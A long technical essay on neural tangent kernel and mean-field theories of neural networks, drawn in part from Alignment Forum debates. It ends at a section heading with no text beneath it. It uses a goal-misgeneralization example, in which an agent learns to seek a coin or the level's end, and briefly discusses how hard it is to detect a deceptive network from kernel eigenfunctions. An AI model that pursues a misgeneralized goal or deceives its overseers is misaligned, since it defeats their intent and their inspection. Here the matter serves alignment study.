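In December 2019 a pseudonymous contributor, interstice, posted a review of the new theory on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Interstice described an "arguably complete understanding" of how networks start out and train "in a certain infinite-width limit", and thought that this explained at least some of the success of ordinary networks. Part of the evidence was that a kernel derived from a deep convolutional network had classified 77 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, a record for kernel methods and only six points below the network itself. But interstice noted that a kernel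 usually does worse than its network, and knew of no attempt to use one on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so twice the data takes eight times as long.

The review said that theoretical research on neural networks was "not yet directly useful for alignment" and aimed for conceptual clarity more than practical tools or even insights into alignment problems. But interstice believed that in the long run it "could be crucial for creating aligned AI". If neural networks became a major part of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), interstice argued, developers would need to understand which solutions training favours, both to choose a class of models and to monitor what the models had learned. Interstice also expected iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal in which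 people train an AI system with the help of earlier versions of it, to require this understanding. It might also strengthen existing methods for inspecting networks and making them robust, interstice thought.

The argument also extended to people who think neural networks can never be secure enough, because understanding why the networks work might make it possible to build the same strengths into a safer kind of model. The advice to alignment researchers was to at least keep track of the theory. It wasn't obvious that they should join in, because universities and companies were already making progress on it.

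On the four-step argument, interstice was confident that training is solvable in the infinite-width limit, thought the limit captured part of what real networks learn, and saw checking the learned functions as a long way off.

The review also covered generalization bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new data. The best bounds at the time guaranteed at least 54 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 3.5 per cent on ImageNet. Both are better than guessing, but a simple test on held-out images gives a far more useful estimate. Interstice valued the bounds mainly as a test of explanations, because a good account of why networks generalize ought to imply a nontrivial bound. A reader replied that bounds might matter more where nobody can set aside representative test data, and might help people judge when an AI system is safe to deploy. Interstice doubted this. Without an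 assumption about how quickly the source of the data changes, the bounds fail when new data come from a different source, which is when a safety check would be most valuable.

### The coin at the end of the level

The most concrete attempt to apply the kernel to a safety question was *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022). The paper came out of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which trains people for alignment research, and was supervised by John Wentworth. It starts with a known example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the intended one. An agent learns to play a video game by trial and error and is rewarded for reaching a coin that always lies at the end of the level. If someone then moves the coin, the agent could go to the coin or to the end of the level. Both goals fit the training data equally well, so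 the agent's inductive bias determines which one it follows.

To claim that the network picks the simpler goal, we need a measure of simplicity. A well-known candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which gives each computer program a weight that roughly halves with every extra bit of length. According to the post, program length can't be the right measure for neural networks, because a very short program computes the parity function, which is hard for networks to learn.

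They proposed the kernel instead. If one treats it as the covariance of a Gaussian process, it assigns a probability density to every possible list of labels $y$ on the training and test inputs together:

$$p(y)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\,y^\top \mathbf K^{-1}y\big).$$

Here $\mathbf K$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of these inputs. The density is high for labels that consist mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues, and low for labels that include a lot of patterns with small eigenvalues. To predict what a network will do, one fixes the training labels and finds the test labels that give the highest density.

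In a toy version of this, the input is a picture of a level and the output is $+1$ for "go right" or $-1$ for "go left". The network learns from correct answers rather than by trial and error, so the kernel formulas apply. In both training levels the exit and the coin are on the right, so both labels are $+1$. In the test level the exit is still on the right but the coin is on the left. A network that learned "end of the level" should output $+1$, and one that learned "coin" should output $-1$.

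Take the two-point kernel from the previous section, with a score of 2 for each training level with itself and 1 between the two. Let the test level score 2 with itself and 1.5 with each training level, so $k=(1.5,\,1.5)$. The standard formulas for a Gaussian process then give the test output a mean and a variance of

$$k\,\mathbf K^{-1}y=1.0,\qquad 2-k\,\mathbf K^{-1}k^\top=2-1.5=0.5,$$

where $\mathbf K$ and $y$ now refer to the training levels only. The value $+1$ lies exactly at the mean and $-1$ lies two units below it, so the density at $+1$ is higher by a factor of $e^{2^2/(2\times0.5)}=e^4$, or about 55. The kernel prior favours "end of the level" by 55 to 1.

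This version is too easy, because when both labels are $+1$, any positive similarity to the training levels favours $+1$. In a fairer test, one training level has the exit and coin on the right (label $+1$) and the other has both on the left (label $-1$). The test level again has its exit on the right and its coin on the left, so it shares its exit position with the first and its coin position with the second. If its similarity scores with them are 1.5 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5, the variance is about 0.83, and the odds are roughly 3 to 1 for the exit. If the scores are swapped, the odds are 3 to 1 for the coin. The prediction depends on whether a shared exit position or a shared coin position gives the higher kernel score, and anyone can compute that before training.

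Training many wide networks and counting their answers would generally give different proportions from these odds, because the spread of the networks' outputs isn't Bayesian uncertainty and depends partly on the covariance of their outputs before training. If that covariance were half the NTK everywhere, the variance in the first toy case would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the odds would rise from 55 to 1 to about 3,000 to 1. The favoured answer would be the same, but a safety argument based on 55 to 1 would have the wrong odds.

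The post reports trouble with the method even in one dimension. A small ReLU network trained on five data points learned a curve with a bump on either side of zero. One researcher then checked whether the kernel prior predicted the bumps. At the first bump, the prior correctly favoured a higher value, but it kept favouring higher values up to about 3, where the network had no such spike. At the other bump, it favoured a value on the wrong side. The researcher concluded that they had probably misunderstood something in the theory or made a mistake in the code. The result is therefore weak evidence against the kernel, but it shows that using the kernel to predict what a particular network learns is harder than the formula suggests.

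Their verdict on what the theory implies for alignment was "Unfortunately, not too much." They found it very hard to express a question such as "is this network deceptive?" in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions. In their experiment, with inputs spread evenly over an interval, most of the eigenfunctions were sine waves. A commenter attributed this to the symmetry of the set-up and suggested that more realistic problems would have quite different eigenfunctions. That may be right, but different eigenfunctions would hardly solve the problem. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs over inputs, while deception concerns why a system produces its outputs. An honest system and a deceptive one can give identical answers on every input that anyone has tried.

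The authors still hoped that others would take the idea further. They wondered whether someone could prove that a given network is very unlikely to learn any algorithm that searches through a tree of possible moves. They also proposed a smaller question, whether a network treats a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass. Researchers could use the kernel to answer this directly, since it takes two inputs and returns a similarity. There is no obvious way to use it to answer the question about search, because many different algorithms can compute the same function.

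### Does gradient descent sample from a prior?

The coin problem needs some account of a network's prior, but this doesn't have to be the NTK. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler one in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. If you repeatedly chose all of a network's weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data, some functions would turn up far more often than others, because many more settings of the weights produce them. Mingard and colleagues claimed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, finds functions with roughly the same probabilities. If so, most of a network's inductive bias exists before training, in how weights translate into functions.

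Random parameters can produce some functions far more often than others, even in a single neuron. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a post that explained this research to alignment researchers, considered a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus a constant is positive. If the two weights and the constant are drawn uniformly from the same interval around zero, the neuron outputs 1 for every input with probability 13/48. By symmetry, it outputs 0 for every input with the same probability, so more than half the time its output doesn't depend on the inputs. It computes "or" with probability 2/48 and "and" with probability 1/48.

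Choosing a real network's weights at random would take far too long to find ones that fit the data, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the results with the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network. They compared these estimates with the results of gradient descent on the task of telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images, from a million different random starts, and stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images, and counted two networks as having learned the same function if they agreed on all 100.

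There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but a few tens of them accounted for 90 per cent of the training runs. The same few accounted for 90 per cent of the Gaussian process's probability, and for the most likely labellings the two methods' probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. They described the prior as the main influence on what a network learns, and the optimizer, batch size and learning rate as smaller influences.

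Mingard and colleagues also ran the comparison with the NTK. Its average error was 1.69 per cent, between the other two. But about a third of the gradient-descent runs produced labellings that the NTK never did, and the NTK strongly favoured one particular labelling with two mistakes. They suspected that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate might be responsible. The kernel solution can therefore get the average error nearly right and still miss many of the functions that a network learns in training.

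*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* links this work to safety only in general terms, saying that people who want to align machine learning systems need to know how and why they work. The idea could be applied more specifically to the coin problem. If training favours functions that many weight settings produce, one could ask whether more settings produce "coin" or "end of the level". The experiments don't answer that question. They define two networks as having learned the same function if they agree on all the test images. By that definition, if the coin were also at the end of every test level, a network that goes to the coin and one that goes to the exit would count as the same function.

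Interstice was sceptical in reply to the post, partly because the evidence shows that functions produced by many weight settings are simple, but not that simple functions are produced by many settings. One of the researchers behind the work agreed, and gave the example of the identity function, which copies its input to its output. It is very simple, but few settings produce it, which might explain why networks struggle to learn it. This is a serious gap for reasoning about safety, because even if an intended goal is simple to describe, training may not be likely to find it.

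Interstice also doubted that gradient descent and random choice would still agree on harder tasks, and found their agreement hardly surprising on test images from the same source as the images both had fitted. The main objection was that the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network leaves its hidden neurons as random as they were at the start, while ordinary training changes them. Interstice thought a satisfactory theory would have to analyse gradient descent in a limit other than the kernel limit.

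The same researcher answered that learned features may be useful for a different reason. A narrow network with random hidden layers can't express the necessary functions, so training has to adjust those layers, but a wide enough network could work without that adjustment. On this view, learned features let a network be smaller but have little effect on how it generalizes. Interstice found this implausible. Gradient descent can produce a neuron that detects cars, whereas a Gaussian process has to approximate one with a huge sum of random functions, which would probably work less well on new pictures. Interstice admitted that this was partly conjecture. Another participant, more sympathetic to Mingard's view, conceded that the tasks in the experiments had been too small to settle the question.

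## The objection that kernel networks do not learn features

In 2021 interstice posted a fuller version of this objection on the Alignment Forum. Hidden neurons in the kernel limit keep the responses they had before training, so a car detector would already have to exist among the random neurons, which interstice thought extremely unlikely. Interstice still regarded the kernel theory as a great advance. Most of the argument came from *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020), which calls the absence of learned features "a fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of networks in practice.

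The readers who replied soon accepted the mathematics. They disagreed about what it implies.

### How the output moves while the neurons stand still

Under the NTK parameterization, training a network with 10,000 hidden neurons moves its output by about 1 but each neuron's response by only about 0.01. The small movements add up because each neuron moves in the direction that its own output weight makes useful. After one step on a single input $x$, with remaining error $\delta=y-f(x)$ and learning rate $\eta$, the movement of the hidden neurons changes the output on another input $x'$ by about

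$$\eta\,\delta\cdot\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_h^2 s_h,\qquad s_h=\sigma'(z_h)\,\sigma'(z'_h)\,(x\cdot x'+1).$$

The output weight $a_h$ appears squared, and with the ReLU no two terms have opposite signs.

Someone who wanted to use the hidden layer for another task might replace the output weights $a_h$ with fresh random numbers $c_h$. The same sum then becomes $\eta\,\delta\cdot\frac1H\sum_h a_h c_h s_h$. Its terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about 0.01. The new output layer receives almost the same signals as it would have without training.

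John Wentworth, who later supervised the attempt to apply the kernel to the coin problem, objected in the comments that a result about one training step proves little, since fitting the data takes many. Interstice replied that the result holds for any number of steps, and Wentworth accepted this after reading the proof by Jacot and colleagues.

Yang and Hu track the hidden layer through what they call the feature kernel,

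$$F(x,x')=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sigma(z_h)\,\sigma(z'_h),$$

which scores two inputs as similar if the hidden neurons respond to them alike. With the factor $1/\sqrt H$, training changes it by an amount of order $1/\sqrt H$ at most, so it is constant in the limit.

Yang and Hu also asked whether scaling the network differently could avoid this. They considered every parameterization that sets the initial weights, the multiplier of each layer and the learning rate as powers of the width. In some of these the outputs blow up, and in others training leaves the function unchanged. They proved that in the infinite-width limit of each of the rest, either the last hidden layer changes appreciably or training follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The default initialization in the software library PyTorch belongs to the kernel group, because it is stable only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion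 to $1/H$. A finite network with these default settings can still learn features. The proof covers fully connected networks whose nonlinearity is either tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU. The result fails for a linear network with one hidden layer in which only that layer trains, because this network learns features and follows a fixed kernel at the same time.

### Output scale, not width

It is natural to blame width for all this. But Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to the scale of the output. They introduced the term *lazy training* for the case in which a model stays close to its linear approximation until training ends. This happens if the error falls a lot while the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights hardly change. For the squared loss, they derived the condition

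$$\kappa=\frac{\lVert f_0-y\rVert}{\lVert Df_0\rVert}\cdot\frac{\lVert D^2f_0\rVert}{\lVert Df_0\rVert}\ll 1,$$

where $f_0$ is the model's output at the start, and $Df_0$ and $D^2f_0$ are its first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first fraction is roughly the distance that the weights have to travel to reach the target, and the second is the relative rate at which the derivative changes along the way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model can be lazy even if $\kappa$ is large.

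Even a model with a single weight, the narrowest possible, becomes lazy if its output scale is large enough. Let $f(w)=\alpha(w^2-1)$, and suppose training starts at $w=1$, where the output is zero, and has a target of 1. If $\alpha=1$, the weight grows to about 1.41 and the derivative rises from 2 to 2.83, an increase of 41 per cent. If $\alpha=100$, the weight grows only to 1.005 and the derivative changes by half a per cent. Here $\kappa=1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

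The same reasoning explains why wide networks become lazy. If a factor $\alpha(H)$ multiplies the sum over the hidden neurons, Chizat and colleagues showed that $\kappa$ is on average at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt H}+\frac{1}{H\,\alpha(H)} .$$

With $\alpha(H)=1/\sqrt H$, both terms are $1/\sqrt H$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and approaches zero as the network widens. With $\alpha(H)=1/H$, the scale of the mean-field limit, the second term is 1 at every width, and neurons can keep moving.

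Chizat, Oyallon and Bach also proved that essentially any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Training then quickly reaches zero error if the model has enough parameters to fit any labels, but the result is a linear method. A proof of fast convergence is therefore not enough to show that a theory explains why neural networks succeed.

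Chizat and colleagues illustrated the difference by training a *student* network to imitate a fixed *teacher* network with three hidden neurons. The inputs have two dimensions, so one can plot each student neuron's input weights as a point in the plane and watch it move. Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment in 2026 with 200 student neurons and an output of $\frac{\alpha}{200}$ times their sum. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weights grew considerably and gathered around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With $\alpha=30$ and the same width, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The factor $1/\sqrt{200}$ of the NTK parameterization corresponds to $\alpha\approx14$, so the lazy student had about twice that output scale.

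Chizat and colleagues also tested whether the lazy student learns worse, which the pictures alone don't show. They trained students with 50 neurons on 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. They varied the size of the initial weights, which in these networks has the same effect as changing $\alpha$, and averaged over ten runs. The test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. In another experiment they made the student wider, and its test error became high with the factor $1/\sqrt H$ but stayed fairly close to zero with $1/H$.

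This task favours neurons that can move, because three neurons in the right places solve it exactly. No such solution is known for photographs, but Chizat and colleagues found that standard image networks also lost accuracy when forced into the lazy regime.

### What happens to pretraining

Developers often train a network on a large general dataset and then adapt it to a task for which they have little data. In the simplest version of this *transfer learning*, they keep the hidden layers fixed and replace the output layer with a new one fitted by linear regression. The regression depends on the hidden layers only through the feature kernel, so if pretraining has left that kernel unchanged, the new predictions will be the same as if the network had never been pretrained. Yang and Hu prove that, in the kernel limit, pretraining is also no better than a random start when developers train the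 whole network on the new task or replace the output layer with a new deep network.

Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, an early method of language pretraining. It learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, so that words with similar uses get nearby vectors. The vectors are commonly tested on analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". Yang and Hu computed the kernel limit exactly, as well as an infinite-width limit with feature learning, and compared both with finite networks. When they plotted the vectors of American cities and states in two dimensions, the points from the kernel limit were essentially random. In the networks that learn features, cities and states separated more clearly as the width grew. The infinite feature-learning network also did best on the analogies, and the finite networks approached its score as they became wider.

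Word2Vec is about the hardest case for a fixed kernel. The network receives each word as a list of zeros with a single 1, so before training any two different words are equally dissimilar, and the kernel has no similarity to build on. With photographs, even random neurons respond similarly to two pictures that share many pixels. Yang and Hu's exact calculation also relied on a simplification for networks without a nonlinearity. The experiment confirms on real text that the kernel limit cannot learn representations, but it doesn't measure how much a modern language model would lose without them.

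A second experiment tested recognition of handwritten characters from a few examples each, and the network kept its output layer from one task to the next. The theorem about transfer doesn't apply to this setup, but the kernel limit still did far worse than the limit with feature learning.

Interstice first wrote that kernel models can't do transfer learning at all, and later corrected this to say that they do the smallest amount possible. If the output layer is kept, the old task affects the kernel solution only by replacing the random starting function with the function learned on that task. Suppose a network first learned to output $+1$ for pictures with eyes, and the new task requires $-1$ for them. An ordinary network could keep its eye detector and reverse the sign of one output weight. In the kernel limit, the old function is wrong on every picture with eyes, and training corrects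 it only on pictures that are similar, under the kernel, to the new training pictures. On the rest, the output stays at $+1$, which is worse than the 0 that a network without pretraining would give. So transfer in this limit helps only if eyes relate to the label the same way in both tasks.

### Whether a universal kernel needs new features

One commenter thought that the lack of new features might do no harm. The NTK is *universal*, meaning that combinations of its fixed features can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. If these initial features are enough for every task, the network needs no others. Interstice at first doubted that the NTK was universal, then conceded the point, but replied that it doesn't settle the matter. A method can change its features repeatedly and have a universal set at every stage, so universality doesn't explain why a kernel's features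 stay fixed. And a universal kernel may need an impractical number of examples to find a fairly simple function. Interstice called this partly speculation, but published theorems support it, showing that fixed features can require large numbers of neurons and examples.

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) examines how many neurons a learner needs when it relies on random features. It begins with a linear target, $w^*\cdot x$, where $w^*$ is an unknown direction in $d$ dimensions. A learner that can adjust its own direction needs one neuron. If it can only combine $r$ random directions, drawn independently of the target, it is limited to the $r$-dimensional subspace they span. On average, a fraction $1-r/d$ of the target's squared length lies outside that subspace, which is half when there are 1,000 dimensions and 500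 random directions.

In the linear case, $d$ random directions solve the problem. For a single ReLU neuron the cost is far higher. The inputs are normally distributed, the target is $\max(0,\,w^*\cdot x+b^*)$ with $\lVert w^*\rVert=d^2$, and the learner combines $r$ fixed features with weights $u_1,\dots,u_r$. Yehudai and Shamir proved that a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

$$r\cdot\max_i|u_i|\;\ge\;e^{\,c\,d}$$

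up to a factor that grows much more slowly, where $c$ is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the size of their weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The reason, roughly, is that a space with many dimensions has exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, and a list of features drawn up in advance can't serve them all. One version of the theorem covers the features of the NTK. Gradient descent on a single neuron, by contrast, is known to learn such a target efficiently.

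The theorem's target is very steep, which weakens the objection. Dividing the target by $d^2$ gives an ordinary neuron with weights of length one, but shrinks the permitted error to $1/(50d^4)$, or two parts in ten billion for 100 inputs. The theorem therefore rules out a very precise imitation of a neuron by fixed features, but leaves open whether a rough one is practical. Yehudai and Shamir also proved that kernel-style training can learn polynomials of limited degree, although the number of neurons in their proof grows exponentially with the degree.

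The cost in examples is easiest to see with a *staircase function*. Let each of $D$ inputs be $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and let the label be

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Only three of the inputs matter, but the learner isn't told which. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all inputs alike, so the product $x_1x_2x_3$ has the same eigenvalue as the product of any other three. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 such products, all equally learnable. By the conservation law for kernel regression, their learnabilities add up to at most the number of training examples, $n$, so each is at most $n/161{,}700$. Learning even half of the $x_1x_2x_3$ term therefore requires more than 80,000 examples.

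A network whose neurons can change during training can take a shortcut by learning the inputs one at a time. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weight for input $x_j$ in proportion to the average of $(y-f)\,\sigma'(z)\,x_j$. If the weights start small, $f$ is near zero and the slope $\sigma'(z)$ is nearly constant, so this average is proportional to the average of $y\,x_j$. That is 1 for the first input and 0 for all the others, so the weight on $x_1$ grows. As it grows, the slope begins to depend on $x_1$, which adds a term for $x_2$ proportional to the average of $y\,x_1x_2$. This is also 1, so the weight on $x_2$ grows as well. The slope then depends on both inputs together, and the weight on $x_3$ grows next.

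With 1,000 examples the signal for $x_1$ is 1, give or take about 0.05, while the averages for irrelevant inputs scatter around 0 by about the same amount, so the relevant input stands out. This sketch shows how learning starts but doesn't prove that it succeeds. However, Simon and colleagues cite several proofs, from 2022 onwards, that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the target has a suitable hidden structure, because the networks learn the relevant features. In the kernel limit this process fails at the first step, because no weight grows enough to change the slope.

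Parity doesn't separate the two kinds of learning well, because gradient descent struggles with it too, even though the kernel fails on it so badly. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the average of $y\,x_j$ is zero for every input, so the staircase has no first step. The difficulty becomes extreme with more inputs in the product. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 30 inputs, and let $g(x)$ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one of its weights. With the squared loss, the labels affect the gradient for that weight only through the average of $y\,g(x)$. There are $2^{30}$ possible subsets, and the squares of this average over all of them add up to the average of $g(x)^2$. For a typical subset, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is therefore about 1/33,000 of the size of $g$, so gradient descent gets almost no information about which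 inputs matter, whether or not the neurons can move.

Another commenter doubted that useful features are so unlikely in a random network. Experiments on "lottery tickets" had found that a large untrained network can contain a smaller one that performs about as well as the whole network does after training. So the car detector, or something close to it, may already be there. But using the smaller network requires setting the weights outside it to zero, which changes each of them by its full size. Training in the kernel limit changes each weight by only a vanishing amount, so it cannot isolate the smaller network this way.

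### Features spread over many neurons

Wentworth accepted that individual neurons barely change but doubted that this rules out feature learning. Researchers who study the insides of networks often find features in weighted combinations of neurons. One of their tools is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the neurons' responses vary most. Thousands of tiny changes in individual neurons might add up to a substantial change along such a direction.

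Some combinations of neurons do change by order one, such as the one in the calculation above that weights each neuron by its own output weight $a_h$. Interstice conceded this and suspected, but did not prove, that all such combinations are built from the derivatives of the output. In the example with 10,000 neurons, a combination chosen without reference to the output weights changes by only about 0.01.

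In the infinite-width limit, principal component analysis on a finite set of inputs gives the same picture after training as before, although Wentworth expected it to pick out exactly the directions in which the neurons had changed together. The analysis depends only on the inner products between the inputs' vectors of neuron responses. Divided by $H$, these inner products are the feature kernel, which stays fixed in the limit. In the example, the vector of responses to one input has length about 100, and training moves it by a distance of about 1. The plots of cities and states also showed principal components, and they looked random in the kernel limit.

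Wentworth also found it implausible that kernels can't learn features, because they seemed to perform about as well as networks on the tasks where people had tried them. If kernels can't learn features, then learned features contribute nothing to that performance, and transfer learning must work for a completely different reason. Wentworth found it easier to believe that people were misreading the theorem. Interstice answered that kernels and networks performed similarly on simple tasks but less so on harder ones, where learned features would matter more.

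Wentworth also found a study that seemed to show transfer with the NTK. interstice read it and saw that the study computed the kernel from a network already trained in the ordinary way, so the features were already there. After interstice described another comparison, in which the gap between finite networks and their kernels was larger on harder tasks, Wentworth moved "moderately" towards the view that kernel models don't learn features.

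### Explaining generalization without features

The Bayesian view of Mingard and colleagues allows a more radical objection, that an explanation of why networks generalize need not mention features. If training finds each function that fits the data about as often as random weights would, a prior over functions is enough to explain why training favours some of those functions over others. Two networks that compute the same function have the same error on new inputs, whatever happens inside them. On this view, features are only part of how a network computes its function.

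This seems right about what an explanation must contain, but it does not answer the objection to the kernel, because the explanation then depends on the prior. At infinite width the prior is a Gaussian process with one fixed kernel, and the symmetry that made the staircase so hard to learn applies to it as well. At finite width, as Pleiss and Cunningham showed, the Bayesian prediction mixes many kernels, and the data determine how much each contributes. Some of those kernels may depend mostly on the three inputs that matter, and the data can favour them, which amounts to feature learning.

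The difference is clearer in transfer between tasks. Suppose a network has two outputs, one for each of two tasks, that share all the hidden layers. In the Gaussian-process limit the outputs are independent, so learning the labels for one task does not change the predictions for the other. At finite width the outputs are dependent because both use the same random hidden neurons, so evidence about one task is also evidence about those neurons. A Bayesian can describe this without using the word "feature", but the prior must then include the dependence between the tasks, which comes from the hidden layers.

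One also cannot simply combine the Bayesian account with an infinite-width limit that does learn features. Yang and Hu show that in such a limit the trained network becomes the same deterministic function for every random initialization, and they call this incompatible with any Bayesian perspective. This leaves no spread of functions to compare with Bayesian probabilities.

How much the missing features matter also depends on what someone wants from the theory. A good prior over functions could be enough to predict an average error, but not to detect an unwanted goal by looking inside a network. In the kernel limit, hidden neurons would respond just as they did before training, so examining them would not show whether an agent had learned to seek the coin or to run to the end of the level.

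## The mean-field reply: another infinite-width limit does learn features

Hidden neurons stay fixed in the kernel limit because of the output scale $1/\sqrt H$, not because of infinite width itself. In April and May 2018, before the dispute over the NTK began, four groups of mathematicians posted papers on the *mean-field limit*, which uses the factor $1/H$ instead and in which neurons keep moving at any width. A defender of infinite-width theory can therefore answer that the critics have refuted only one of the two limits. The mean-field limit does describe networks that learn features, but it has no general formula for the function a network learns, and such a formula was the main attraction of the kernel limit.

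### From single neurons to a cloud

With one hidden layer, the network is now

$$f(x)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_h\,\sigma(w_h\cdot x+b_h).$$

The smaller factor also shrinks each neuron's gradient to order $1/H$, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $H$. In a network with 10,000 neurons, training then moves each weight by about 1, compared with about 0.01 in the kernel limit. The output moves by about 1 in both. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, get the same effect by keeping the learning rate fixed and taking a number of steps proportional to $H$.

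The output is now a plain average over neurons, so it depends only on what share of the neurons has which weights. Write $\theta=(a,w,b)$ for the parameters of one neuron and $\phi(x;\theta)=a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ for what it contributes. Each neuron is a point in the space of possible $\theta$, the whole network is a cloud of such points, and for very large $H$ a density $\rho$ describes the cloud:

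$$f(x)=\int \phi(x;\theta)\,\rho(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Training changes the distribution of the neurons' parameters. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) compares this distribution to a gas, which can be described by its density without tracking each particle.

### The mean-field equation

Under gradient flow with the squared loss, every neuron slides downhill on a surface $\Psi$ that depends on all the other neurons:

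$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(\theta')\,d\theta',$$

$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E\big[y\,\phi(x;\theta)\big],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E\big[\phi(x;\theta)\,\phi(x;\theta')\big].$$

The averages run over the data. $V$ is low where a neuron's response agrees with the labels, so it draws neurons towards useful responses. $U$ is high for two neurons that respond alike, so it pushes neurons away from duplicating each other's responses. Together they equal the average of $(f(x)-y)\,\phi(x;\theta)$, which compares the neuron's response with the network's remaining error. Once that error is zero everywhere, the surface is flat and the neurons stop moving.

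If every point of the cloud moves this way, the density changes according to

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which neurons accumulate at $\theta$. The right side is the rate of arrivals minus departures, computed from the divergence $\nabla_\theta\cdot$ of the current of neurons, $-\rho_t\nabla_\theta\Psi$, which is density times velocity. Fluids obey the same kind of equation, because fluid can flow from place to place but cannot vanish in one spot and reappear in another. The equation does not contain the width $H$, and it is nonlinear because the surface $\Psi$ changes as the neurons move.

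Mei and colleagues proved that a finite network's training closely follows this equation if the steps are small and the width $H$ is much larger than $D$, the number of parameters in one neuron. Their theorem assumes a bounded nonlinearity and training that never uses an example twice. The gap is at most roughly $e^{CT}\sqrt{D/H}$, where $T$ is the training time and $C$ is a constant, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer.

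One of their experiments shows features forming. The inputs have 320 dimensions and come from two classes that differ only in how widely the data spread along 60 of the directions, so a network has to find those directions to separate the classes. They trained 800 ReLU neurons on this problem, and the error fell to a very small value, with long plateaus between drops. The mean-field equation reproduced both the plateaus and the drops. It also predicted a failure on a related task, using a nonlinearity that falls before it rises. Training there ended at a low or a high error depending on the size of the initial weights, and the equation tracked both runs.

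Sirignano and Spiliopoulos examined the cloud directly by training networks on handwritten digits at widths from 1,000 to 250,000 and plotting a histogram of the output weights after training. The histograms for widths 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 were nearly identical, as expected if the cloud approaches a limit. They also proved that the weights of any two neurons become statistically independent as the width grows, a property physicists call *propagation of chaos*.

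### A kernel that learns

The mean-field limit has a tangent kernel too. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, write the change of the output as

$$\frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial t}=-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[M_t(x,x')\,(f_t(x')-y(x'))\big],$$

where $M_t(x,x')$ is the inner product of a neuron's gradients at the two inputs, averaged over the cloud at time $t$. Jacot and colleagues had the same equation with a kernel that never changes. Here the kernel changes along with the neurons, so the network can come to treat two inputs as similar because the task rewards it. But $f_t$ alone no longer determines what happens next, and anyone who wants the kernel at a later time has to follow the whole cloud until then.

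A tiny example allows an exact comparison. Suppose the neurons are linear, with no constant $b$, so that $f(x)=m\,x$, where the slope $m$ is the average of $a_hw_h$. All the weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and the only training example is $x=1$ with label 2. Yang and Hu showed that in such a network each neuron's later weights are a fixed linear combination of its two starting weights, with the same coefficients for every neuron. With infinitely small steps, their recursion reduces to a single equation for the slope, which one can set beside that of the kernel limit:

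$$\text{mean field: }\ \frac{dm}{dt}=2\sqrt{1+m^2}\,(2-m),\qquad\qquad \text{kernel: }\ \frac{dm}{dt}=2\,(2-m).$$

The factor in front of $(2-m)$ is the tangent kernel. It stays at 2 in the kernel limit, but in the mean-field limit it rises from 2 to $2\sqrt5\approx4.47$, so the network reaches 95 per cent of its target at $t\approx0.91$, compared with $t\approx1.50$ in the kernel limit. The initially round cloud of neurons also stretches by a factor of 2.06 along the line $a=w$ and shrinks to 0.49 of its width across that line, which aligns the neurons with the task. Both limits end at the same function here because only one slope fits the data. With many inputs and nonlinear neurons, they generally end at different functions that fit the training data equally well.

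### When training reaches the lowest possible error

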